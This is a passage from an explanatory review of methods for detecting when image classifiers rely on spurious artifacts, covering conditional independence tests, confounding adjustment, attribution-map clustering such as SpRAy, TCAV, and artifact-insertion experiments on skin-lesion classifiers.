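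The argument from the causal graph fails here because it assumes that, once the label is fixed, the feature under test is independent of every other feature the network might use. Thickness violates this assumption because it affects both the score and the doctor's decision to use a ruler, making it a second common cause missing from the graph. A larger sample would only make the false alarm more certain, and a vote among tests wouldn't help because they would all detect a real association.

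Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that meaningful image features are not independent in this way, and that the tester has to decide what information to include in a feature. The 2020 paper adds that the method will flag any feature that contains a relevant one. The flag on the ruler is correct in that weaker sense, because the ruler carries information about thickness, but most readers will take "the classifier uses rulers" to mean something stronger.

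The gap also appears in trained classifiers. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) examines methods that make predictions more stable when someone edits a protected attribute in the image. These methods did not necessarily reduce the differences in predictions between groups with the same true label, which are what a conditional dependence test detects.

Confounding can also hide reliance. Suppose the network uses rulers, and each one lowers the score by 0.18. Thick lesions score 0.72 with a ruler and thin ones 0.42, so the mean with a ruler is 0.66, the same as without. Partial correlation would detect nothing, although a nonlinear test might detect that the individual scores differ. The nonlinear test would also fail if doctors placed rulers at random and the ruler swapped the scores, lowering thick lesions to 0.6 and raising thin ones to 0.9. Half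 the scores would be 0.6 and half 0.9, with or without a ruler. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses effects on individuals that leave the overall distribution unchanged.

### Matching and adjustment

If the auditor knows how thick each lesion is, the repair is simple. Compare images with and without a ruler among thick lesions, do the same among thin ones, and average the differences according to how common each group is:

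A = Σ P(t) × (mean score with ruler at thickness t − mean score without ruler at thickness t)

In the example, A = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0, which is correct. Matching is an alternative that pairs each ruler image with a similar image that has no ruler.

Both methods need some images with rulers and some without at every thickness. If doctors measured every thick lesion and no thin ones, the auditor could not separate the effect of the rulers from that of thickness. Errors in the thickness records also affect the result. If the records put 10% of thick lesions in the thin group and 10% of thin ones in the thick group, the adjusted difference is still 0.08, nearly half of the original 0.18. Any cause the auditor hasn't measured, such as the camera, can still produce a false alarm or hide reliance on the rulers.

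An auditor can remove some of the confounding by comparing images with the same full diagnosis. The label "benign" covers moles, keratoses and several other conditions, which may differ both in the scores the model gives them and in how often doctors photograph them with a ruler. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) takes adjustment further in an audit of rankings by testing whether a protected attribute is associated with rank, both before and after accounting for information relevant to the task. If the paper's causal assumptions hold, each of the four possible combinations of results points to a different causal structure.

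Adjusting for a numeric variable, such as thickness in millimetres, is harder than adjusting for a category, because the auditor must model how the other variables change with it. Spisak (2021), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling*, shows that partial rank correlation, a popular choice, gives too many false positives when relationships are slightly curved or distributions slightly irregular. He proposes a test that models how the suspected confounder varies with the target, then shuffles the confounder's values only in ways that fit this model. In simulations with 1,000 cases, when a confounder contributed about 4% of the variance in the predictions, the test detected it at least 94% of the time. In a model that predicted intelligence from brain scans, the test flagged the phase of the project in which each scan took place as a confounder.

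An auditor might instead try to adjust for a lesion's whole appearance at once by comparing images with similar embeddings. This will not remove the confounding if the embedding leaves out thickness, and it may remove the effect under investigation if the embedding includes the ruler. Thams and Lundborg (2026) study the bias that embeddings can introduce into such tests in *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing*.

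### Following features through training

Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence*, ran the tests repeatedly during training. In their kernel test, they also corrected a weakness of the 2021 procedure by shuffling values only among images with the same label, so a difference in spread between diagnoses no longer counts as dependence.

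Their first network received 100 numbers, of which only the first and last determined the class. At the start of training, the tests flagged 26 numbers. After about 13 passes through the data, they flagged only three, including the two that mattered. At that point, the network was no more accurate than a simple linear model. From the 45th pass, the tests flagged only the correct two. The researchers had drawn the irrelevant numbers independently of everything else, so the method's main assumption held.

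The results were less clear when the features overlapped. A second network learned to tell handwritten threes from eights, and Penzel and colleagues tested 20 features, each measuring how far an image was from the average picture of a digit or a type of clothing. One test flagged almost all of them throughout training. By the end, the vote still flagged about as many clothing features as digit features. They suspect noise, since most of the distances were nearly the same. The overlap may also contribute, because all 20 distances come from the same pixels, so an irrelevant one can vary with a relevant one.

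They then trained two networks to recognise melanoma on more than 33,000 ISIC images, testing the twelve features from the 2021 study after every batch. One network had been pretrained to classify everyday photographs, and the tests flagged a quarter of the features before it had trained on any skin images. The other started from random weights, and the tests initially flagged none. After about 200 batches, the tests flagged roughly 60% of the features in both. The pretrained network seemed to depend more on the lesion's border, and the other more on dermoscopic structures, the fine patterns that dermatologists see through a magnifier.

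Both networks also appeared to use the archive number, which Penzel and colleagues explain as a stand-in for the image's source. They interpret a flag more cautiously than the 2021 paper does, writing that the method can establish that information flows between a feature and the prediction, but not that changing the feature would change the prediction. Even the claim about information flow is too strong for the archive number, unless "flow" includes an association that exists only because the number and the prediction both depend on the source.

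Networks can also be trained to meet the same condition. *DISCO* (2025) penalises a network when its predictions remain associated with unwanted attributes among images with the same label. The paper proves that predictions that fully meet the condition are free of indirect and spurious effects, but the proof depends on an assumed causal model, as does the argument of Reimers, Runge and Denzler.

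### Betting against independence

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test concepts that a user names in words, such as "tail" or "stick". They measure how much of a concept an image contains with a vision-language model, which represents pictures and text in a common form. Instead of fixing the true label, they test three null hypotheses:

- Across the population, the prediction is independent of the concept.
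- The prediction is independent of the concept once the other concepts on the user's list are known.
- For one particular image, adding the concept to some that are already known makes no difference to the distribution of predictions.

The second works like adjusting for other variables. Images with sticks may get higher scores for "dog", but "stick" is not important in this sense if "tail" and "paws" account for the association. In the earlier example, the test could remove the suspicion about the ruler only if "thick lesion" were on the list.

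Each test is a betting game. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the null hypothesis is false. In each round of the second test, the computer takes an image's real concept value and a substitute drawn at random from the values that would be plausible given the other concepts. The gambler wins if the real value fits the prediction better than the substitute, according to a rule based on earlier rounds. Wealth after round t is

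K(t) = K(t−1) × (1 + v × κ)

where v is the share of the money at stake and κ is the payoff, both between −1 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For a 5% false-positive rate, the gambler must turn one unit into 20. Strong dependence gets there in fewer rounds, so Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly they reach the target. They also limit the expected share of false discoveries when testing many concepts at once.

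The guarantee limits how often the test reports a dependence that doesn't exist. For the second and third hypotheses, it holds only if the random draws come from the right distribution, which Teneggi and Sulam had to estimate for real photographs. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the test will find a real dependence. In their experiments on the second hypothesis, a version of the test that compared values in a simple linear way almost never found one, however strong it was.

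Even when the test correctly reports that a model's predictions depend on a feature, the model may not rely on that feature. Teneggi and Sulam trained a network to count coloured digits in artificial images, and it was more than 99% accurate. They had generated the images so that the numbers of green fives and orange threes together affected how many red threes were likely to appear. In images with at least one orange three, the test found the green fives important to the network's count of red threes.

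The green fives and orange threes indicated the more likely number of red threes, but one image in ten had the other number. A network that guessed from them would have been wrong far more than 1% of the time, so this one must have been counting the red threes themselves. Teneggi and Sulam compared their test results with Grad-CAM maps, which highlighted only the red threes. They warn that such maps can mislead users by leaving out the green fives. But for an auditor who wants to know whether erasing the fives would change the count, the maps were probably more useful than the test results.

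## Explanation maps and clusters of them

Grad-CAM, whose maps highlighted the red threes in Teneggi and Sulam's experiment, is one of many methods that produce attribution maps. An attribution map scores each pixel in an image by how much of the prediction the method attributes to it. An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on rulers can make a map for a photograph containing one and check whether the ruler's pixels score highly. The methods differ in how they divide the credit among pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a good first example because its arithmetic is easy to follow.

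### How a map divides up a score

LRP starts from the classifier's score and works back towards the pixels. Each unit in a network computes its value from units in the layer below, so LRP divides the unit's credit, or relevance, among those lower units in proportion to what each contributed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the rule as

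r_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) × r_j

where r_j is the relevance of unit j and z_ij is what the lower unit i contributed to it. If a unit with a relevance of 0.6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two lower units, they get 0.4 and 0.2. A unit that feeds several others adds up its shares. At the end, the relevances of all the pixels add up to the score f(x). Some can be negative, which means that those pixels counted against the class.

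The rule has several variants. One weights positive and negative contributions differently, and another spreads relevance evenly over a patch of pixels, which makes the map coarser. Different variants can therefore produce different-looking maps of the same model's prediction.

A pixel's share of the score also isn't the same as its effect on the score. Suppose a unit adds up the evidence for "horse" and outputs the sum, capped at 1. In one photograph, the horse contributes 1 and a copyright tag contributes 1. The output is 1, and LRP assigns half of it to each as relevance. Deleting the tag lowers the sum from 2 to 1 but leaves the output at 1, so the classifier doesn't rely on the tag for this photograph.

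### From single maps to clusters

Reading maps one at a time is slow and can mislead. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that a model that relies on a shortcut can still produce sensible maps for images that lack the artifact. An auditor who doesn't already suspect a particular artifact might look at many maps before finding a suspicious one.

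Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to search a whole dataset:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of one class.
2. Normalise the maps to a common size. For their photographs, they summed the relevance within each cell of a 20-by-20 grid.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it. The number of links per map is the logarithm of the number of images.
4. Use the pattern of links to work out how many groups there are, and assign each map to one.
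5. Look at the images and maps in each group.

The fourth step uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. W has a 1 for each pair of linked maps and a 0 for every other pair, and D lists how many links each map has. The number of eigenvalues of L that equal zero is the number of completely separate groups. Six maps that form two unconnected triangles, for example, give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. If one link joins the triangles, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now zero, but the jump from 0.44 to 3 still indicates two groups. This jump is the eigengap, and it fades as groups overlap more. (Lapuschkin and colleagues use a rescaled version of L so that they can compare sets of different sizes.)

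### The horses with a copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small image patches. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The two classifiers recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

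The network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while those of the Fisher vector classifier often highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. The tagged pictures came from one online collection of horse photographs, and the benchmark's users had apparently overlooked the tag for years. SpRAy divided the Fisher vector maps into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other show-jumping equipment, tags in upright photographs, and tags in wide ones.

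The researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". The car picture is the more convincing test because it has no horse, no hurdle and nothing else from the online collection except the tag. These edits show that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag in these pictures, but they don't measure the tag's average effect over the dataset.

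The researchers already knew about the tag from reading individual maps, but SpRAy led them to a shortcut in the network that they had missed. The network needed square images, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. In one cluster of aeroplane maps, the relevance lay along the padded top and bottom edges.

The researchers tested this on all the aeroplane photographs by making them square in five other ways. Each lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most, and sky-blue padding lowered it less than cropping or a random colour. They repeated the test on about 4,700 photographs without aeroplanes, where plain padding in a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score. The network was therefore using the smooth border as a sign of an aeroplane, although the researchers add that it did not mainly depend on the border.

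### What an outlier cluster can mean

The hurdles are a less certain case. Both classifiers found horses more often in photographs with hurdles. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the Fisher vector classifier was using the hurdles, whereas the network was responding to horses and riders in mid-jump. Only the maps support this distinction, and editing out the hurdles would have tested it directly.

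Images can also form a cluster because they look alike, since relevance depends on what is in the picture and photographs with the same composition tend to produce similar maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues checked for this by clustering the original photographs too. Aeroplanes against a clear sky formed a group in the photographs alone, but the tagged horses were separate only in the maps of the Fisher vector classifier. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) likewise clusters the brain scans and their maps.

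Inspecting clusters of explanation maps can't show whether a classifier relies on an artifact or on something that accompanies it. If doctors place rulers beside most thick lesions, then most photographs in a cluster whose maps highlight thick lesions will also contain rulers, and an auditor who looks through them will notice the rulers first. Some researchers have therefore followed up clusters of skin images by inserting the suspected artifact into other photographs.

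Resizing the maps can also affect the clusters. The horse tag produced two clusters, probably because its position in the shrunken map depended on the shape of the photograph. The grid's resolution made little difference for Lapuschkin and colleagues, who got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.

The choice of map mattered much more in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025), which applied SpRAy to a melanoma classifier trained on ISIC's 2019 collection. With pixel maps, photographs with a dark microscope circle formed a cluster because the circle is always in about the same place, but photographs with rulers were scattered among the rest. The ruler photographs formed a cluster only when the researchers used relevances from a layer inside the network and ignored location. An auditor who used only the pixel maps could have concluded that rulers didn't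 matter.

Pahde and colleagues also warn that an outlier cluster may reflect medically valid reasoning that the model rarely needs, so experts have to inspect it. Conversely, a dominant artifact may not stand out. A timestamp they had planted in images of the digestive tract was not clearly an outlier when they grouped the network's internal units by how the network used them.

When Delzer and Bender coloured half of the handwritten zeros in a dataset red, SpRAy separated the explanation maps neatly into two clusters, one for colour and one for shape. But it was unreliable when the features were complex or when very few training images broke the link between artifact and label, which is also when a model is most likely to learn a shortcut.

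### Maps of models with a known answer

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on models whose reliance on an artifact they had controlled. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. To make a model rely on an artifact, the researchers added one of the following to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

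Each model's "spurious score" for an artifact and a class was the share of images that switched to that class when the artifact was added. The test used only images that lacked the artifact and that the model had not already assigned to the class. A model counted as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the artifacts, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three artifacts and every class.

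The spurious score is an insertion test, so the study compares explanations with the results of an intervention. But the spurious score only counts changes of class. If a tag slightly raised all the classifier's scores without changing a decision, the spurious score would be zero, so a "normal" model may still rely on the tag a little.

Adebayo and colleagues tested four kinds of map, not including LRP, all based on how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. They compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the artifact, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. They called 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high. The table gives the results for images with the tag. The first number in each pair is for models that relied on the tag, and the second is for models that ignored it.

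| Type of map | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The second numbers are the study's false alarm measure. All are above 0.4, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps highlighted the tag even when the model wasn't using it. In one case (gradient maps of dogs), models that ignored the tag came closer to the ideal map than models that relied on it.

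A value of 0.4 is hard to interpret alone. The ideal map is dark except for the tag, so a map could resemble it partly by being dark in the same places. The researchers set their benchmark for low similarity by comparing random images with each other, rather than with an ideal map. The difference between the paired numbers is more informative, and it never exceeds 0.21. A bright tag in one of these maps is therefore weak evidence of reliance.

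The maps also missed real reliance. For models that relied on blur, similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35.

An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without it. To test this case, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal models on unaltered images and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone. But for three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak or borderline by their own scale, so the maps did differ. Two normal models trained from different starting weights might differ just as much, so the comparison can't show whether the shortcut affects the maps of unaltered images.

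### Concept tests and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tried TCAV, which tests a concept the user chooses, such as a hospital tag. The user collects images that contain the tag and fits a linear classifier on the network's internal representations to separate them from other images. This gives a direction that stands for the tag. TCAV then measures whether a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class.

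TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the maps. It detected the tag and the stripes in models that relied on them and did not flag them in normal models, but it was less reliable for blur. It also worked only when the researchers tested for the artifact itself. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they couldn't distinguish models that relied on an artifact from normal ones. They considered a method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

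The third type of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. For models that relied on an artifact, more of the top-ranked images contained that artifact. But to see this, the auditor has to start from an image that contains the artifact and recognise what the top-ranked images have in common.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only a randomly chosen group received a warning about possible artifacts. The table shows the median answers.

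| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that received a warning and saw TCAV results clearly rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations are ineffective when the artifact is unknown. Even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV results rated the spurious model a point lower than those who saw no explanation, so the explanations had some effect. But their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, and a model with that rating could easily end up in use.

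### The reply from Explainer Divergence Scores

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to how the earlier study measured success. When they applied its similarity measure to made-up maps of simple shapes, perfect maps scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965, so a high similarity may mean very little.

The Explainer Divergence Score measures how accurately a classifier can tell from an explanation whether the model that produced it relies on an artifact. For each planted artifact (a small square, a stripe or noise), researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

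Integrated Gradients maps scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of artificial shapes and at least 0.987 on another. Concept-based explanations scored lower, between 0.57 and 0.74. On the second set of shapes, the maps scored at least 0.984 even for images without the artifact, from classes the artifact had never marked. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that would alert a person to the shortcut.

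The two groups disagree mainly about what to measure. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether maps look right and whether people can use them. Cardozo and colleagues asked whether maps contain any information that separates the two kinds of model, and they agree that people often can't see it. The groups come closest to a factual conflict over whether a shortcut affects maps of images without the artifact. Cardozo and colleagues show that it can, at least for simple shapes, and the ambiguous similarities from the X-rays and dogs don't contradict this.

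This result is of limited help to an auditor with one suspect model. The second classifier was trained on 70 models that the researchers already knew relied on the same artifact, so the result doesn't show that it could detect an unknown one. The classifier may also have detected some other effect of training on altered images. This is plausible because its scores were near-perfect even on unaffected images, which didn't contain the planted artifact and whose class the artifact didn't indicate.

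### Discovery and confirmation in recent work

Maps can work well when the artifact is small and always in the same place. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) added a marker, a white square of five by five pixels, to the top left corner of every car picture in a training set of cars and cats. The model trained on these pictures was 98% accurate on test images with the marker and 63% accurate without it, which confirms that it relied on the marker without needing a map. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell in that corner for every marked image, and rarely did so for a model trained without the marker. For the model trained with the marker, the brightest point also fell there in 92% of unmarked images.

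*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that combine images and text, and looks for predictions in which one of the two gets an unusual share of the credit. A marker planted in pictures of handwritten digits raised the image's average share from 39.6% to 74.9%. At the stricter of two thresholds, the method flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. The paper also links the flagged cases to specific edits that change the prediction. Like SpRAy's outliers, though, these cases stand out only if most of the predictions used for comparison don't depend on the shortcut.

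Other recent methods rely more on agreement between explanations. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks parts of the image by attribution and tests for shortcuts by correlating the rankings of three models. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches for suspicious concepts automatically, using statistics on which concepts are active together inside a network. It links graffiti to freight cars and bird feeders to hummingbirds, and cites earlier reports of the same pairs as support. Two methods can agree because both detect the same co-occurrence, so such agreement is weaker support than a test that edits the image or the network.

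*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) intervenes by finding a suspicious feature inside the network from a single image and switching it off, which reduced reliance on the artifact with little loss of accuracy. The seven classes it examined already had known shortcuts, so this is better evidence for confirming a suspected artifact than for discovering a new one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) intervenes during the search, removing pieces of the image one at a time and checking whether the important ones lie outside the object. Networks of the same design differed substantially in how much they relied on spurious correlations, depending on how they were trained.

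In methods that use learned concepts, the direction meant to represent a concept may also represent something else. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that such directions often classify a concept accurately while depending heavily on features that merely accompany it. A "ruler" direction could partly be a "large lesion" direction, and TCAV would then indicate that a model is sensitive to rulers when it responds only to lesion size.

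*Hide and Seek* (2026) also rates TCAV less favourably than Adebayo and colleagues did. It trained models with increasingly strong shortcuts and checked whether the importance of genuine concepts fell along with accuracy on clean images. TCAV's scores did not correlate significantly with accuracy on either of two datasets (r = 0.27 and −0.42). Tracking this decline is a different task from testing one named artifact, so TCAV could do well at one and badly at the other.

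*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) treats any map shown to a user as a claim about causes that needs its own test. A map passes only if altering the highlighted region changes the output more than the best trivial control does, for more than one kind of alteration. No map method passed on a detector that classified 96 of 100 edited frames as real, because the detector's output hardly changed whatever the researchers altered. Most of the same maps passed on another detector, so an auditor can't assume that a method validated on one model will be reliable on the next.

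## Inserting the suspected artifact

When a cluster suggests an artifact, an auditor can paste that artifact into photographs and see whether the scores change. *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch, 2020) applied both clustering and insertion to the same skin classifier, so its results show whether the two methods lead to the same conclusion. The classifier was a DenseNet121, a standard image network, with an AUC of 0.869 on test images.

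### Clustering photographs together with their maps

SpRAy groups attribution maps without using the photographs behind them. Mikołajczyk and colleagues considered this a flaw. Relevance at the bottom of a map could come from a ruler or from an unusual structure at the lower edge of a lesion, and the two photographs might still end up in the same cluster. Their own method, Global Explanations for Bias Identification (GEBI), clusters each photograph together with its map:

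1. Compute an attribution map for every image of one class.
2. Adjust the contrast of the images and maps in the same way.
3. Compress each image to 10 numbers and each map to 20. They used Isomap, a method that tries to keep similar items close together, because simply shrinking the pictures could lose the fine structures of a lesion.
4. Join the two lists into one list of 30 numbers.
5. Cluster the lists.
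6. Look through the clusters for a possible artifact.
7. Insert that artifact into images and measure the change in score.

They settled on four clusters. The first contained mostly dark lesions with clear borders, and the second contained textured lesions with many visible structures. The third contained photographs with round or rectangular black frames. The fourth contained mainly pale lesions, very often with a ruler, and also included single hairs and blue markings. The researchers were pleased with the first two clusters, which seemed to group lesions by appearance, and treated the frames and rulers in the other two as suspected artifacts.

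Their appendix shows how much the clusters depend on the procedure. SpRAy's original procedure produced two large clusters of maps and two small ones, with 14 and 4 images. Compressing the maps with Isomap gave four clusters of similar size, but photographs with black frames appeared in all of them. The framed photographs formed their own cluster only when the input included the photographs as well as the maps.

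Adding the photographs makes the clusters easier to interpret but weaker as evidence about the classifier. Ten of the 30 numbers describe the photograph alone, so framed photographs might group together even for a classifier that didn't use frames. The maps probably affected the clusters, since clustering the photographs alone sorted them mostly by colour.

### Frames, rulers and red circles

The researchers randomly chose 884 benign and malignant lesions and made three edited copies of each image. They added an identical black frame to the first copy. To the second, they added a ruler, varying its size, angle and position slightly. To the third, they added a red circle at a random place on the skin or the lesion. The circle served as a control because red circles don't occur naturally in the ISIC archive. The table gives the changes in score in percentage points.

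| Inserted feature | Lesions | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | Malignant | 30.77 | 62.43 |
| Black frame | Benign | 32.04 | 63.66 |
| Ruler | Malignant | 2.21 | 22.01 |
| Ruler | Benign | 1.23 | 19.91 |
| Red circle | Malignant | 2.27 | 15.51 |
| Red circle | Benign | 1.50 | 12.78 |

At a cut-off of 0.5, the frame raised the number of benign lesions classified as malignant from 31 to 228. The paper divides this increase of 197 by 884 lesions and reports that 22% changed class. If the 884 include the malignant lesions, as the description suggests, the share of benign lesions that changed class was higher.

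Inserting rulers changed the scores no more, on average, than inserting circles that the network was not expected to have learned. The researchers had identified two suspected artifacts from the clusters, and the insertion test supported only one. The fourth cluster may have formed because pale lesions look alike and rulers happen to be common in images of them.

The evidence that the classifier does not rely on the ruler is weaker than the evidence that it relies on the frame. In at least one photograph of each diagnosis, adding a ruler moved the score by about 20 points, more than any circle did, and in a few cases it changed the classification from malignant to benign. The paper reports no spread and no significance test, so these shifts could be isolated cases or the extreme end of a real effect. It also doesn't specify whether the averages use absolute or signed changes, so increases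 and decreases may have cancelled out.

The red circle is also a doubtful control. Adding it changed the network's prediction from benign to malignant for about 1.5% of the images, and the researchers suggest that the network may have confused it with the blobs, dots and streaks of a malignant lesion. An edit that didn't resemble these features might have moved the scores by only half a point, and the two-point change from a ruler would then look like a small but real effect.

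The circle is far too small to compare with the frame, which blacks out the whole edge of the picture. Any large dark area may have caused some of the 31-point effect. A border of the same width in grey or skin colour would have separated that effect from the effect of the frame itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues made a similar comparison using several kinds of padding around their aeroplanes. The researchers also tested only one network, and they inserted artifacts because they considered clean removal too difficult, although removal does not always give the same answer as insertion.

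### The same test on other networks

Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2025), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness*, repeated the insertion test on three kinds of network, with several versions of each artifact. They copied the rulers from real photographs. They also inserted glasses at eye level to test networks that label faces as male or female. In the training set for those networks, 11.2% of the men and 1.4% of the women wore glasses.

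They then trained each network again, this time pasting the artifact at random into training images of both classes. The last column shows how these networks responded when the chance of pasting was 50%. "Switched" means the predicted class changed after insertion.

| Artifact | Network | Switched, ordinary training | Main direction | Switched, random insertion in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
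| Frame | DenseNet121 | 25.6% | 99% to malignant | 0.7% |
| Frame | EfficientNet-B2 | 6.7% | 95% to malignant | 4.1% |
| Frame | Vision transformer | 66.6% | 100% to malignant | 2.1% |
| Ruler | DenseNet121 | 1.9% | 79% to benign | 1.2% |
| Ruler | EfficientNet-B2 | 2.3% | 97% to benign | 2.1% |
| Ruler | Vision transformer | 2.5% | 93% to benign | 0.5% |
| Glasses | DenseNet121 | 7.8% | 90% to male | 2.4% |
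| Glasses | EfficientNet-B2 | 6.9% | 79% to male | 2.3% |
| Glasses | Vision transformer | 2.3% | 89% to male | 1.4% |

The frame result for DenseNet121 is close to the 22% from 2020, but the results for the other two networks differed from DenseNet121's by a factor of about three or four, one higher and one lower. Their ordinary test results did not predict these differences. The vision transformer had the highest F1 on unaltered images, a score that combines the share of cancers found with the share of alarms that are correct, but inserting frames cut its F1 from 88.9% to 32.2%.

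Glasses and frames also show how poorly co-occurrence predicts reliance. Glasses were 7.8 times as common in pictures of men as in pictures of women, and by the researchers' hand counts, frames were 5 times as common in malignant images as in benign ones. Yet of the networks tested, the vision transformer was affected most by frames and least by glasses. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues suspect that it is sensitive to artifacts surrounding the image because it compares patches across the whole picture, but they didn't test this. Frames also fill more of the picture than glasses do, and Hermann and colleagues had found that networks give more weight to larger features.

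### A ruler effect in the wrong direction

In the hand counts, rulers appeared in 29.3% of malignant images and 21.1% of benign ones. A network that had learned this association would raise its malignancy score when a ruler appeared, but most of the predictions that switched changed to benign. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues say that earlier research linked rulers to benign lesions, but both the earlier counts and their own link rulers to malignant ones.

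One possible explanation is that the association in the training images differed from that in the counted sample, which mixed two years of the ISIC collection. Another is that the pasted rulers covered part of the lesion or broke up its outline, hiding some of the evidence for cancer. The test would then measure the effect of altering the lesion as well as reliance on rulers.

The retrained networks make the second explanation more plausible. In the hand-counted sample, 5% of benign images and 26% of malignant ones have a frame. Pasting a frame into half the images of each class would raise those shares to 53% and 63%, making frames a much poorer clue. If the network had reacted to frames because they were a good clue, retraining with the added frames should remove most of the reaction, and for DenseNet121 it did.

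With rulers, more than half of the prediction switches remained for DenseNet121 and about nine tenths remained for EfficientNet-B2. Either random insertion did not break the networks' reliance on rulers, or pasting in a ruler disturbs the image in a way largely unrelated to what the networks learned about rulers.

Sunglasses hide a person's eyes, so they should cause some errors even in a network that has learned nothing about who wears glasses. The direction of the switches can help distinguish these errors from those caused by a learned association. Before random insertion, 79% to 90% of the switches in DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2 were to male. Afterward, the remaining switches were split almost evenly between male and female. The earlier imbalance fits a learned association, while lost information would produce an even split.

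Small differences between the retrained networks mean little, though. When the probability of pasting a ruler was 50%, 75% and 100%, the vision transformer had 37, 290 and 34 switches, respectively. No plausible effect of the training method would follow that pattern, so much of the variation probably comes from random differences between training runs.

The overall percentages also understate the ruler's risk. Mikołajczyk and colleagues (2022) inserted five rulers into about 7,530 test images and found an average of 81 switches, or about 1%. But 76 of these went from malignant to benign, a number equal to 7.5% of the malignant lesions in the test set. That figure would matter far more to a clinic, whatever caused the switches.

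### Ink on the skin

An artifact can also be physically added to the subject before it is photographed. For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 pigmented lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) with and without violet surgical ink on the skin. They scored the photographs with a commercial network approved as a medical device in Europe. Healio summarised this analysis. They also cropped the photographs to cut out the ink. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

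| Photographs | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Moles correctly cleared (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 (95.7%) | 90 (84.1%) | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 (100%) | 49 (45.8%) | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 (100%) | 104 (97.2%) | 0.993 |

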